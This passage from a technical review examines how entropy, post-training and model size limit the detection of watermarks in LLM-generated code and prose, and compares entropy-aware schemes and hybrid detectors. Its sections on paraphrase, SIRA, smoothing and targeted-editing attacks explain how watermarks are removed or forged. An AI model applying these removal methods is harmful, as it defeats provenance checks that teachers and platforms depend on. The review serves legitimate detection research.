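The 70B model's detection rate rounded to zero at every temperature. Its working programs had a median p-value of 0.43 at temperature 1.0 and 0.36 at 1.4, close to the 0.5 expected without a watermark. The 8B model's detection rate reached 29% at temperature 1.4, but 29% of its programs no longer worked at that temperature. The comparison is fairest where the two models were about equally correct. The 8B model got 89% of programs right at temperature 1.2, and the detector flagged 11% of those, while the 70B model got 90% right at temperature 1.4 and the detector flagged none.

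At temperature 1.0, however, the watermark grew stronger from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters and nearly vanished at 70 billion. The median p-value for working programs was 0.31 for the 1B model, 0.28 for 3B and 0.18 for 8B. The four models also come from three different Llama releases, whose training may differ in other ways. The table shows that the 70B model was much harder to watermark than the 8B model, but not that size was the reason.

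Detection rates for code are misleading if they include broken programs. At temperature 1.4, the detector flagged 72% of everything the 1B model wrote but only 29% of the programs that worked. Fernandez and colleagues explain that broken programs often contain repeated text, which inflates the detection rate. In one example, the 8B model at temperature 1.4 renamed a small table of costs "databaseOfDiscountedValues". The program had a detection p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰ but failed its tests. The version the same model wrote at temperature 0.8 was correct and had many comments, but its p-value was 0.21.

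The programs were also short, averaging 80 tokens in one collection and 180 in the other. If the signal per token stayed the same, the 8B model at temperature 1.4 would need about twice as much code for its median working program to reach the detection threshold. The 70B model would need roughly 75 times as much. A large software project could contain that much code, unlike a homework exercise.

### Why a higher temperature may not help

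A sufficiently certain model stays certain even at a higher temperature. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another token has the rest, a temperature of 1.4 lowers the first token's probability only to 0.96. The code experiments also used top-p sampling with p = 0.95, which then keeps only the first token, so the choice carries no watermark signal. With two possible tokens, this happens whenever the more likely one has an original probability above about 0.984.

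The 70B model's nearly constant share of working programs fits this explanation. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) found a similar pattern on science and mathematics questions. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 and no longer excluding unlikely tokens cut the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B by 3% of its original value. The corresponding drops were 19% for the 70B base model, which had no post-training, and 20% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy is only indirect evidence about entropy, because a capable model may also recover better from an odd word.

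Temperature has a much larger effect on prose. When Llama 3.1 8B rewrote Wikipedia articles into texts of 400 to 600 tokens, the median p-value of the Gumbel watermark in English fell from 0.015 at temperature 0.8 to 0.00015 at 1.0 and 7 × 10⁻⁹ at 1.2. In Russian, it fell from 0.04 to 2 × 10⁻²⁴ over the same range. An automatic score for similarity to the original dropped from 0.91 to 0.84 in Russian but only from 0.96 to 0.95 in English. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that, in languages it saw less of in training, the model is harder to steer without loss, although the similarity score may also be less reliable outside English.

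Green-list watermarks can work even at low temperatures if the software adds the bias δ before dividing the logits by the temperature. The effective bias is then δ divided by the temperature, so δ = 2 acts like a bias of 4 at temperature 0.5. Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) give this as one reason the green-list scheme did best at temperatures from 0 to 0.7 in *MARKMYWORDS*, their benchmark for text watermarks. They used a bias of 5 in that range. When the model always takes the top token, this bias lets a green token replace a red one almost 150 times as likely.

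Watermarking does little harm to an essay, where many wordings are acceptable. Another language model rated the benchmark's watermarked book reports, stories and news articles within 1% of unwatermarked ones. On multiple-choice questions, however, the same watermark settings caused Llama 2 to make 5–10% more mistakes and Mistral 2–7% more.

### Differences between models of similar size

Piet and colleagues concluded that entropy is the key factor in watermarking and does not necessarily follow model size. For example, Mistral 7B had more entropy than Llama 2 7B, although both have the same number of parameters. This difference also depends on the task. They attribute Mistral's smaller loss on multiple-choice questions to greater certainty in its answers there.

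*WaterMax* (Giboulot and Furon, 2024) compared three post-trained models using prompts from the same benchmark. Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had the highest average entropy, followed by Llama 3 8B and then Llama 2 7B, for which many tokens were almost certain. The strength of the green-list and Gumbel watermarks followed the same order. Both worked well on Phi-3-mini and very poorly on Llama 2, where even a green-list bias of 3 left few texts detectable.

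The smallest of these models had the most entropy, which is consistent with an effect of size, but the two Llama models differed widely in entropy despite being nearly the same size. Giboulot and Furon attribute such differences to training and fine-tuning, but their experiment doesn't separate the two.

The two studies got different results for Llama 2 partly because their detectors allowed different false positive rates. Piet and colleagues needed a median of about 60 tokens to detect the watermark at a false positive rate of 2%, while Giboulot and Furon missed most texts of up to 256 tokens at a rate of one in a million. For the same signal per token, the stricter rate requires about 5.4 times as much text. Piet and colleagues also used a stronger bias at most temperatures. Whether a model counts as hard to watermark therefore depends partly on the false positive rate the operator will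 accept.

The Meta experiments compared several model sizes within each family, which the two earlier studies did not. Larger models tended to carry weaker watermarks when rewriting text. Model family also mattered, as noted earlier, since Gemma 3 had low entropy at every size.

### How post-training narrows the distribution

Yang and colleagues used the branching factor to measure the effect of post-training. The branching factor is e raised to the average Shannon entropy per token in nats, so a value of 4 means that the model has, on average, as much choice as if four tokens were equally likely at each step. The researchers generated 50 responses per prompt from base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, at temperature 1 with top-p sampling (p = 0.9). The tasks included exam questions, news articles and stories.

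Post-training typically reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold. At the start of a response, the reduction could be tenfold, for example from 12 to 1.2, which lowers entropy from 2.5 to 0.18 nats per token. Yang and colleagues also compared post-training with model size, model generation and the amount of information in the prompt. Post-training had by far the largest influence on every task, often close to 80% of the total.

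The size effect was sometimes tiny. On science and mathematics questions at temperature 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 1.28 for Llama 3 70B. A general drop in entropy with size therefore probably does not explain the whole gap between the 8B and 70B models in the code experiment. The larger model may be unusually certain when rewriting a working program, or the later release may have had narrower post-training.

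Post-training usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers in which people or another model preferred one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, trains the model to produce answers that score highly. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor for one series of models writing stories after different stages of post-training.

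| Training stage | Branching factor | Entropy per token |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.05 | 1.40 nats |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.35 | 0.85 nats |
| After further training with DPO or PPO | 2.17 | 0.77 nats |

If the Gumbel watermark's signal falls in proportion to entropy, detecting it with the same statistical confidence takes about three times as much text from the final model as from the base model. Most of the drop in entropy came from training the model to imitate examples, and the later preference training added little. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected preferences on the model's newest answers preserved more of the variety.

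Whether supervised fine-tuning or DPO reduces the branching factor more depends on the model. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning cut it by 42% and DPO by 21%. In the 13-billion version, the reductions were 15% and 26%. Developers can therefore influence how much entropy is available to a watermark through their choice of training method, without changing the model's size.

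Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training mainly steers a model toward standard openings, such as "Sure", whose continuations were already predictable in the base model. To test this, they let the Llama 3 70B base model write most of the text and had a small instruction-tuned model supply a word whenever the base model was unsure. Most of these interventions came early in the response, and the base model's branching factor fell quickly afterward.

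The branching factor also tended to fall as a response grew longer, in both base and post-trained models, even when the prompt was random characters. Later parts of an answer may therefore carry less watermark signal per token, and a text's z-score may grow more slowly than the square root of its length. Unexpected information in the middle of a response can raise the branching factor again.

### Detection at different levels of entropy

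These measurements cover entropy but not watermark detection. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* relates the two for one post-trained model, Gemma 7B Instruct. The model answered 5,233 general prompts, which the paper divides into five equal groups by the entropy of the responses. It tests the detector on the first 100 tokens of each answer so that differences in length could not affect the result.

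Detection accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for the fifth of prompts with the least entropy than for the fifth with the most. In one case, the detector classified only 75% of texts in the lowest-entropy group correctly. Half of the texts were unwatermarked, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

The strength of the watermark mattered even more. Across all prompts, raising the green-list bias from 0.5 to 3 increased accuracy from 58% to 90%. An operator can therefore partly offset the lost entropy with a stronger bias, but this adds distortion. The study gives post-training as a reason for low entropy, but it tested only post-trained models, so its accuracy figures don't measure the effect of post-training.

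### A base model and its instruction-tuned version under attack

Li and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Both models continued web texts with a green-list watermark of context width 1. The researchers attacked the output with SIRA, which replaces the most surprising words, and with ordinary rewriting by a language model. They ran the comparison twice, once with each model's default prompt format and once without the chat wrapper, the fixed text around a message that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins.

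The table shows the instruction-tuned model's result minus the base model's, in percentage points. The attack columns use the quality-gated success rate described earlier.

| γ and prompt format | Detected before the attack | Successful rewriting | Successful SIRA attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.25, default format | −4.5 | +17 | +16 |
| γ = 0.25, no chat wrapper | 0 | +2 | +9 |
| γ = 0.5, default format | −1.5 | +18 | +21 |
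| γ = 0.5, no chat wrapper | +2 | +6 | +12 |

With the default format, the attack success rate was 16 to 21 percentage points higher on the instruction-tuned model. Without the wrapper, the gap shrank to between 2 and 12 points. With about 100 texts per result, chance could produce differences of up to about 14 points, so the remaining gaps are weak evidence of a difference between the models.

Detection rates before the attack differed by less than 5 points, which gives little support to the idea that lower entropy caused the larger gap by making the watermark weaker and easier to remove. The quality requirement could also explain the gap, because if the instruction-tuned model wrote better texts to begin with, more of them would still pass the quality check after an attack.

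When Li and colleagues counted removal regardless of quality, the gap was 5 to 11 points with the default format. Without the wrapper, the instruction-tuned model's watermark was harder to remove in three of the four comparisons. The experiment did not measure entropy, so it cannot show whether post-training weakened the watermark or the two models responded differently to the prompt format. The wrapper might push a chat model into the predictable style that Yang and colleagues describe, but nobody has tested this with a watermark.

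### What fluency changes for an attacker

Better language models can help attackers remove a watermark even if they don't make the watermark itself weaker. The operator needs a model with several plausible tokens at many positions, but the attacker needs only one acceptable rewording of the text. The attacker's model can even be deterministic, because words chosen without the key carry no watermark signal. Its low entropy is a problem for the attacker only if the model copies too much of the original text.

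Models that rewrite text well have been widely available for years. In tests by Piet and colleagues, GPT-3.5 removed the two best watermarks at least 60% of the time. They had chosen watermark settings for detection in short texts rather than for resistance to removal, which probably helped the attack. Even so, translation into Russian and back succeeded less than 20% of the time at all but one temperature. When the newer Gemini 1.5 Pro was simply asked to paraphrase each text, the watermark detectors in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* performed close to random guessing.

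An attacker doesn't always need such a capable model. The smoothing attack worked with a reference model of only 125 million parameters, although the model's small size seemed to limit the quality of the text.

Text quality is hard to measure. Piet and colleagues rejected perplexity because it favors repetitive text. Giboulot and Furon, however, tested several measures and kept only perplexity and ROUGE-L, which counts shared word sequences, because only these changed consistently with the strength of the watermark.

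Watermarking can change a text's perplexity, but perplexity doesn't necessarily capture what readers care about. Low perplexity can simply reflect a loss of variety, as in the looping Gumbel texts described earlier. It can also mislead when comparing models, since the model with the most predictable output may score best but have the least entropy for embedding a watermark.

### Reasoning models and the largest current models

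Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer. Yang and colleagues compared instruction-tuned Llama models with versions trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. On exam questions, the reasoning versions had a lower branching factor at every length, including the first few tokens, so their lower entropy isn't just a result of writing longer responses. *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) argues that existing watermarks face significant challenges on reasoning models and proposes a design that treats the reasoning and the final answer separately.

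No published study appears to have measured how entropy affects watermark detection in the largest models of 2026. Detection research still uses much smaller models. *Signature filtering* (2026), for example, tested four watermarks on six models with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters. The largest model in the Meta experiments, Llama 3.3 70B, dates from 2024.

Extrapolating from these models is risky because post-training and model family can matter more than size. The detection rate of about 80% reported for OpenAI's watermark on 200-token passages suggests that a current commercial service can still produce detectable text. But we can't tell from this single average whether the missed passages had low entropy, or how the rate differs between essays, code and short factual answers.

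## Watermarks and detectors that take entropy into account

When a detector scores every token equally, positions where the model had no real choice add noise to the total. Some designs reduce this noise during generation by leaving those positions unmarked or changing how the software draws the green lists. Others change only the detector, giving those positions less weight.

The table shows how much a green-list detector with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 gains by ignoring the near-certain positions in a 200-token text. The text has 50 informative tokens, chosen from nearly flat distributions, and 150 near-certain positions, where one token has a probability of 0.99.

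| Tokens scored | Expected surplus of green tokens | Standard deviation without a watermark | Expected z | Texts with z above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200, equally | 21.7 | 7.1 | 3.1 | about 15% |
| Only the 50 informative ones | 19.0 | 3.5 | 5.4 | about 97% |

Dropping 150 tokens removes an eighth of the surplus but halves the noise. In general, dropping tokens raises z if the average gain of the remaining ones grows by more than the square root of the factor by which the text shrinks. Here the text shrinks to a quarter of its length, so the average gain has to more than double, and it rises from 0.11 to 0.38.

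Weighting positions by entropy works better than dropping low-entropy ones when some positions have intermediate entropy. If a text has 50 nearly flat positions, 50 even choices between two tokens and 100 near-certain positions, scoring them all equally gives an expected z of 4.3. Dropping the near-certain positions gives 5.7, and dropping the even choices as well gives 5.4. Weighting each position in proportion to its expected gain gives 6.0.

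Dropping tokens from the test does not have to raise the false positive rate. *Signature filtering* states that the test on the remaining tokens stays valid if the rule for dropping tokens does not depend on their hidden colors. A rule based on entropy meets this condition, because a model computes entropy from the text without using the key.

### Marking only uncertain positions

*Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) introduces SWEET, a watermark for computer programs. Before generating each token, the software computes the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution and adds the green-list bias only if the entropy is above a fixed threshold. The detector recomputes the entropies, discards the positions below the threshold and calculates the ordinary z-score for the rest. It therefore needs the key, the threshold and a model that can reproduce the entropies.

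Lee and colleagues tested SWEET on StarCoder, a code model, using three sets of Python problems. The table compares settings that lower the share of correct programs by at most about a tenth of its original value. The detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of human-written programs.

| Problems | Correct without a watermark | Green list: correct / detected | SWEET: correct / detected |
|---|---|---|---|
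| HumanEval | 33% | 30% / 40% | 33% / 84% |
| MBPP | 38% | 35% / 18% | 34% / 59% |
| DS-1000 | 26% | 24% / 15% | 24% / 38% |

A stronger bias can make the ordinary green list more detectable than SWEET, but it breaks more programs. On DS-1000, it raised the green list's detection rate to 79%, but only 9% of the programs worked. SWEET at a stronger setting had a detection rate of 65%, and 19% of its programs worked.

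Running the original model on every suspicious text takes a lot of compute, and giving it to an outside verifier risks leaking it. In *Invisible Entropy*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace the original model with a much smaller predictor. An embedding model turns the preceding text into a list of numbers, and a small neural network uses these to predict whether the next token's entropy is high or low. The generator and the detector both run this predictor, which has about 130 million parameters in total, compared with 15.5 billion for StarCoder.

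On HumanEval, the detector found 78.7% of programs marked this way, and 78.9% of those marked with SWEET when StarCoder itself computed the entropies. On MBPP, the rates were 53.4% and 53.6%. Slightly fewer programs worked than with SWEET, 29% compared with 30% on HumanEval and 30% compared with 32% on MBPP. The researchers trained the predictor on MBPP, so the HumanEval result is better evidence of how well the predictor transfers.

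Invisible Entropy also searches for a suitable entropy threshold for each text, partly by comparing counts of green tokens. Gu, Wang and colleagues argue that this leaves the false positive rate unchanged because z has the same distribution at every threshold. That holds for a threshold fixed in advance, but a threshold chosen using the green tokens in the text being tested depends on the hidden colors, so the operator has to measure the false positive rate on ordinary text.

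### Balancing the green and red lists

SWEET leaves the green lists random, so two equally likely tokens can still have the same color, in which case the choice between them carries no signal. *SSG* (Gu, Du and Grundy, 2026) prevents this by sorting the tokens by logit and pairing the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on. The key, the preceding token and the two tokens in a pair determine which of the two is green.

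With pairing, the green mass always lies between (1 − p)/2 and (1 + p)/2, where p is the probability of the most likely token. For two equally likely tokens, it is always one half, which doubles the average gain from 0.19 to 0.38. The expected z of a 200-token text of such choices rises from 5.4 to 10.8. A token with probability 0.99 still leaves almost no room for a signal. Pairing only the two or four most likely tokens and splitting the rest at random gives most of the benefit and takes less time.

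Gu, Du and Grundy argue that SSG preserves text quality because the average increase in logits across the vocabulary is the same as for random lists. But a green-list watermark's signal equals its distortion at each position, so SSG must distort more. They found no consistent harm from this in their tests, where adding SSG changed the share of correct programs and mathematics answers by about −5 to +5 percentage points.

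An SSG detector needs more information than a SWEET detector. An error in the estimated entropy only makes a SWEET detector count the wrong positions, but an error in the token ranking can make an SSG detector assign a token the wrong color. SSG therefore depends directly on the ranking staying stable between generation and detection.

### Weighting tokens at detection

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, keep the ordinary green-list generator and change only the detector. Their method, EWD, gives each token a weight W that grows with its spike entropy, starting from zero when the outcome is certain. The score is

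z = (ΣW over green tokens − γ·ΣW) / √(γ(1 − γ)·ΣW²),

where the sums without a qualifier run over all tokens. With equal weights, this is the ordinary z-score. The detector needs the key and a model to compute the entropies, but no threshold separating high entropy from low.

Lu and colleagues calculated how often a detector with a threshold of z = 2 would miss 200-token watermarked texts with a low average spike entropy of 0.608. It would miss 84% of them if it scored all tokens equally, 42% with SWEET's rule, which keeps only 24 of the 200 tokens, and 33% with EWD. The calculation uses Kirchenbauer and colleagues' lower bound for the number of green tokens, so the actual miss rates should be lower.

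Gu, Du and Grundy tested all three detection rules, with and without SSG, using γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The table shows the share of watermarked texts detected at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and the last two rows are web text and news.

| Text and model | Green list | SWEET | EWD | Green list + SSG | SWEET + SSG | EWD + SSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
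| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22% | 29% | 33% | 39% | 50% | 51% |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 38% | 54% | 57% | 59% | 62% | 74% |
| HumanEval, Llama 3 8B | 13% | 8% | 27% | 14% | 24% | 59% |
| MBPP, Llama 3 8B | 21% | 74% | 88% | 86% | 93% | 97% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 64% | 80% | 74% | 89% | 100% | 99% |
| C4, Llama 3 8B | 81% | 91% | 95% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| CNN/DailyMail, Llama 3 8B | 72% | 88% | 92% | 98% | 95% | 98% |

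EWD beat equal scoring in every row, including both kinds of prose. SSG usually added more on code than on prose. The Llama results on code warrant some caution because, at the same nominal rate, 8.5% of unwatermarked HumanEval programs and 13.6% of unwatermarked MBPP programs were also flagged.

For these results, the detector had the original prompt, which someone checking a student's homework would not have. With a generic prompt instead, EWD with SSG detected 28% of Qwen's HumanEval programs, compared with 43% for EWD alone. On Llama's MBPP programs, the combination still detected 86%, compared with 83% for EWD alone.

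A detector can compute the entropies with a smaller model. When Gu, Wang and colleagues replaced StarCoder with a 1-billion-parameter version in the EWD detector, detection fell from 78% to 75% on HumanEval and from 68% to 57% on MBPP.

TextSeal applies the same idea to the Gumbel watermark. Sander and colleagues multiply each token's score by a weight that ranges from 0.1 at the text's lowest-entropy position to 1 at its highest-entropy position. The small minimum weight barely weakens detection. In the green-list example with 50 informative tokens, z is still about 5.4 if the other 150 tokens get a weight of 0.1 instead of being dropped.

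Weighting changes the distribution of the total score in unwatermarked text, so the detector replaces the exact gamma distribution with one that matches the weighted score's mean and variance. On a million Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each, the measured false positive rate never exceeded the nominal one.

For answers written by Qwen3.5-27B, entropy weighting lowered the median p-value from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁷ when a compressed model with 0.8 billion parameters estimated the entropies, and to 6 × 10⁻⁹ when the full 27-billion-parameter model did. The small model needed 1.4 gigabytes of graphics memory, and the large one needed 50.

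A Gumbel detector can also account for unknown entropy without running a language model. In *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection*, Ma (2026) calculates how likely each observed pseudorandom number would be under many possible next-token distributions, averages these likelihoods, and compares the average with the likelihood for unwatermarked text. Wrong assumptions about the model's distributions can make this detector miss more watermarked text but do not raise its false positive rate. On text from two open models, it improved on a simpler version in all eight comparisons where there was room to improve, but the best existing score generally outperformed it.

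*Signature filtering* also avoids entropy calculations. If a text fails the ordinary test, the detector removes a learned set of tokens that tend to make the test unreliable, then repeats the test. In the reported experiments, this raised detection from 8–31% to 78–99% on weakly marked and low-entropy text. However, the second test gives unwatermarked text another chance to be flagged. In one example, filtering raised the z-score of a watermarked passage from 1.63 to 6.67, but also that of an unwatermarked passage from −0.14 to 1.66.

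### When entropy filtering adds little

Fernandez and colleagues found much smaller gains when models rewrote passages from Dickens. They tried entropy thresholds from 0 to 2.0 and counted a watermark configuration as improved if some threshold strengthened detection by more than 5% on at least half of the 100 passages. Only some configurations did, and their median improvement never exceeded 20%. Choosing the best threshold after seeing the results also makes filtering look more effective. For WaterMax, which picks the best-scoring of several unmarked drafts, every threshold weakened detection, because the signal doesn't depend on the entropy of individual tokens.

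The gains were probably small in part because the detector calculated different entropies from those at generation. The model had Dickens's original sentence in its prompt while rewriting, so it could predict the next word with near certainty. The detector had only the rewritten text, so it could assign high entropy to the same position. Filtering then keeps positions that carry no signal and may discard some that do. Filtering also has less noise to remove in prose with few near-certain tokens.

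### Combining a watermark with an ordinary detector

When a text has almost no watermark signal, no weighting can recover one. In *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, Dara Bahri and John Wieting of Google DeepMind therefore add evidence from ordinary detectors, which look for features of machine-written text, such as unusually predictable wording, and need no key. One detector they tested is a RoBERTa classifier, a small language model they trained to tell their model's answers from those of people and another model.

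The simplest combination is a cascade, which flags the text if the watermark score is high enough and otherwise uses the ordinary detector's result. Another version also clears texts with very low watermark scores. The most accurate of the recommended methods is logistic regression, which learns how much weight to give each score.

On the fifth of prompts with the lowest entropy, combining the Gumbel watermark with the RoBERTa classifier through logistic regression raised accuracy from 75% to over 95%. Across all prompts, the watermark alone reached 90.4%, the classifier alone 86.0% and the combination 98.3%. The two detectors make different mistakes because the classifier's accuracy hardly depends on entropy. Adding a poor detector can reduce accuracy, however, and a simple cascade with RADAR lowered it from 90.4% to 85.4%.

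This accuracy requires giving up the watermark's statistical guarantee. Because the key is random, an operator can calculate a watermark's false positive rate regardless of who wrote the text. An ordinary detector's false positive rate depends on whose writing it is tested on, and it may be higher for writers unlike those in the calibration data. Bahri and Wieting also chose thresholds to maximize accuracy rather than to limit false positives. Their tests used equal numbers of machine-written and other texts, so an accuracy of 95% could mean a false positive rate as high as 10%.

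Sander and colleagues reject the trained SynthID-Text detector because its estimates depend on the training data, which leaves its false positive rate uncontrolled.

A cascade also changes the system's security, because an attacker removing the mark must get past both detectors, while a forger needs to fool only one. A forger could succeed without the key by imitating the model's style.

### Choosing the strength from the required detection rate

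Operators often set the green-list share γ and the bias δ by trial and error. Wang and colleagues calculate them from the required power, which is the true positive rate at a chosen false positive rate. For a text of T tokens, the power is approximately

Φ((√T·(γ′ − γ) − q·√(γ(1 − γ))) / √(c·γ′(1 − γ′))).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, γ′ is the probability that a token is green when the watermark is applied, and q is the detection threshold for z. The constant c accounts for dependence between tokens and equals 1 if there is none. The operator can limit distortion and find the settings with the highest power, or fix the power and minimize distortion. The operator does this calculation once, before generation, and uses the same settings for every token.

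The method calculates γ′ as if the model had a wide choice at every position. For 50 tokens, a 5% false positive rate, γ = 0.5, δ = 1 and c = 1, the formula predicts a power of 97%. If every position is instead an even choice between two tokens, the average gain is half as large and the power is about 50%.

The close match that Wang and colleagues found between predicted and measured green-token rates does not rule out such errors. They fitted a line whose slope could differ from 1, so the fit could be close even if every measured rate were lower than predicted by the same proportion. Their main tests also used 50-token prose from GPT-2, OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, with a further test on Gemma 2 9B. An operator who wants to mark code would do better to measure γ′ on code from their own model and use that value in the formula.

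### The security cost of selective marking

SWEET puts its entire signal at high-entropy positions, so an attacker who redraws those tokens removes all of it. The smoothing attack and SIRA both look for such positions. But an ordinary green-list watermark is hardly safer. In the example with 50 informative tokens, redrawing those 50 leaves an expected surplus of 2.7 green tokens and a z-score of 0.4, which is too weak to detect.

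A filtering detector can make targeted editing harder. In the earlier 200-token text with 100 open and 100 near-certain positions, the average z starts at 5.6 under equal scoring, and an attacker who knows where the model was uncertain has to spoil 31 scores to bring it down to 4. If the detector counts only the open positions, the average z starts at 7.6 and the attacker has to spoil 48.

This calculation assumes that the detector can still identify which positions were open. A language model's prediction depends on all the preceding text, so an edit can change the entropy at later positions as well as the seeds. Suppose SWEET marked 50 flat positions, and after some edits the detector misses 10 of them and counts 10 unmarked ones instead. The expected z falls from 5.4 to 4.3, even without counting scores that the edits spoiled directly. With SSG, an edit can also rearrange the pairs and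 change the colors of unedited words.

Attackers can also use the small models that estimate entropy for a detector. If the 130-million-parameter predictor that replaces StarCoder became public, an attacker could use it to find the places worth editing.

Attacks that exploit uncertainty have worked against both SWEET and EWD. As described earlier, smoothing removed nearly all of SWEET's watermarks, and RLSpoofer's forgeries succeeded against both schemes more than half the time.

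Gu, Wang and colleagues tested Invisible Entropy by renaming variables in HumanEval programs. This is close to a targeted attack, because names are among the few free choices in code. The AUC stayed around 0.9 for Invisible Entropy and EWD, but fell below 0.8 for SWEET and below 0.2 for the ordinary green list. The last figure is puzzling, because a watermark that has disappeared should give an AUC of about 0.5.

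Other tests used attackers who did not seek out uncertain positions. After GPT-4o-mini paraphrased Qwen's HumanEval programs, EWD detected 5.5% of them on its own and 7.3% with SSG. On mathematics answers, adding SSG lowered detection from 22.7% to zero for DeepSeekMath-7B but raised it from 1.5% to 12.1% for Llama 3 8B. In tests of TextSeal, weighting kept its advantage as attacks became stronger. *Signature filtering* kept most of its gains for green-list watermarks when researchers scrambled sentences and altered 25% to 50% of the tokens.

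The hybrid detectors that used the RoBERTa classifier performed well against random word replacement, but the researchers had calibrated them on text altered in the same way. Paraphrasing reduced the watermark detectors to nearly chance accuracy, so the hybrid detectors then depended mostly on the ordinary detectors, which were about 70% to 80% accurate on their own.
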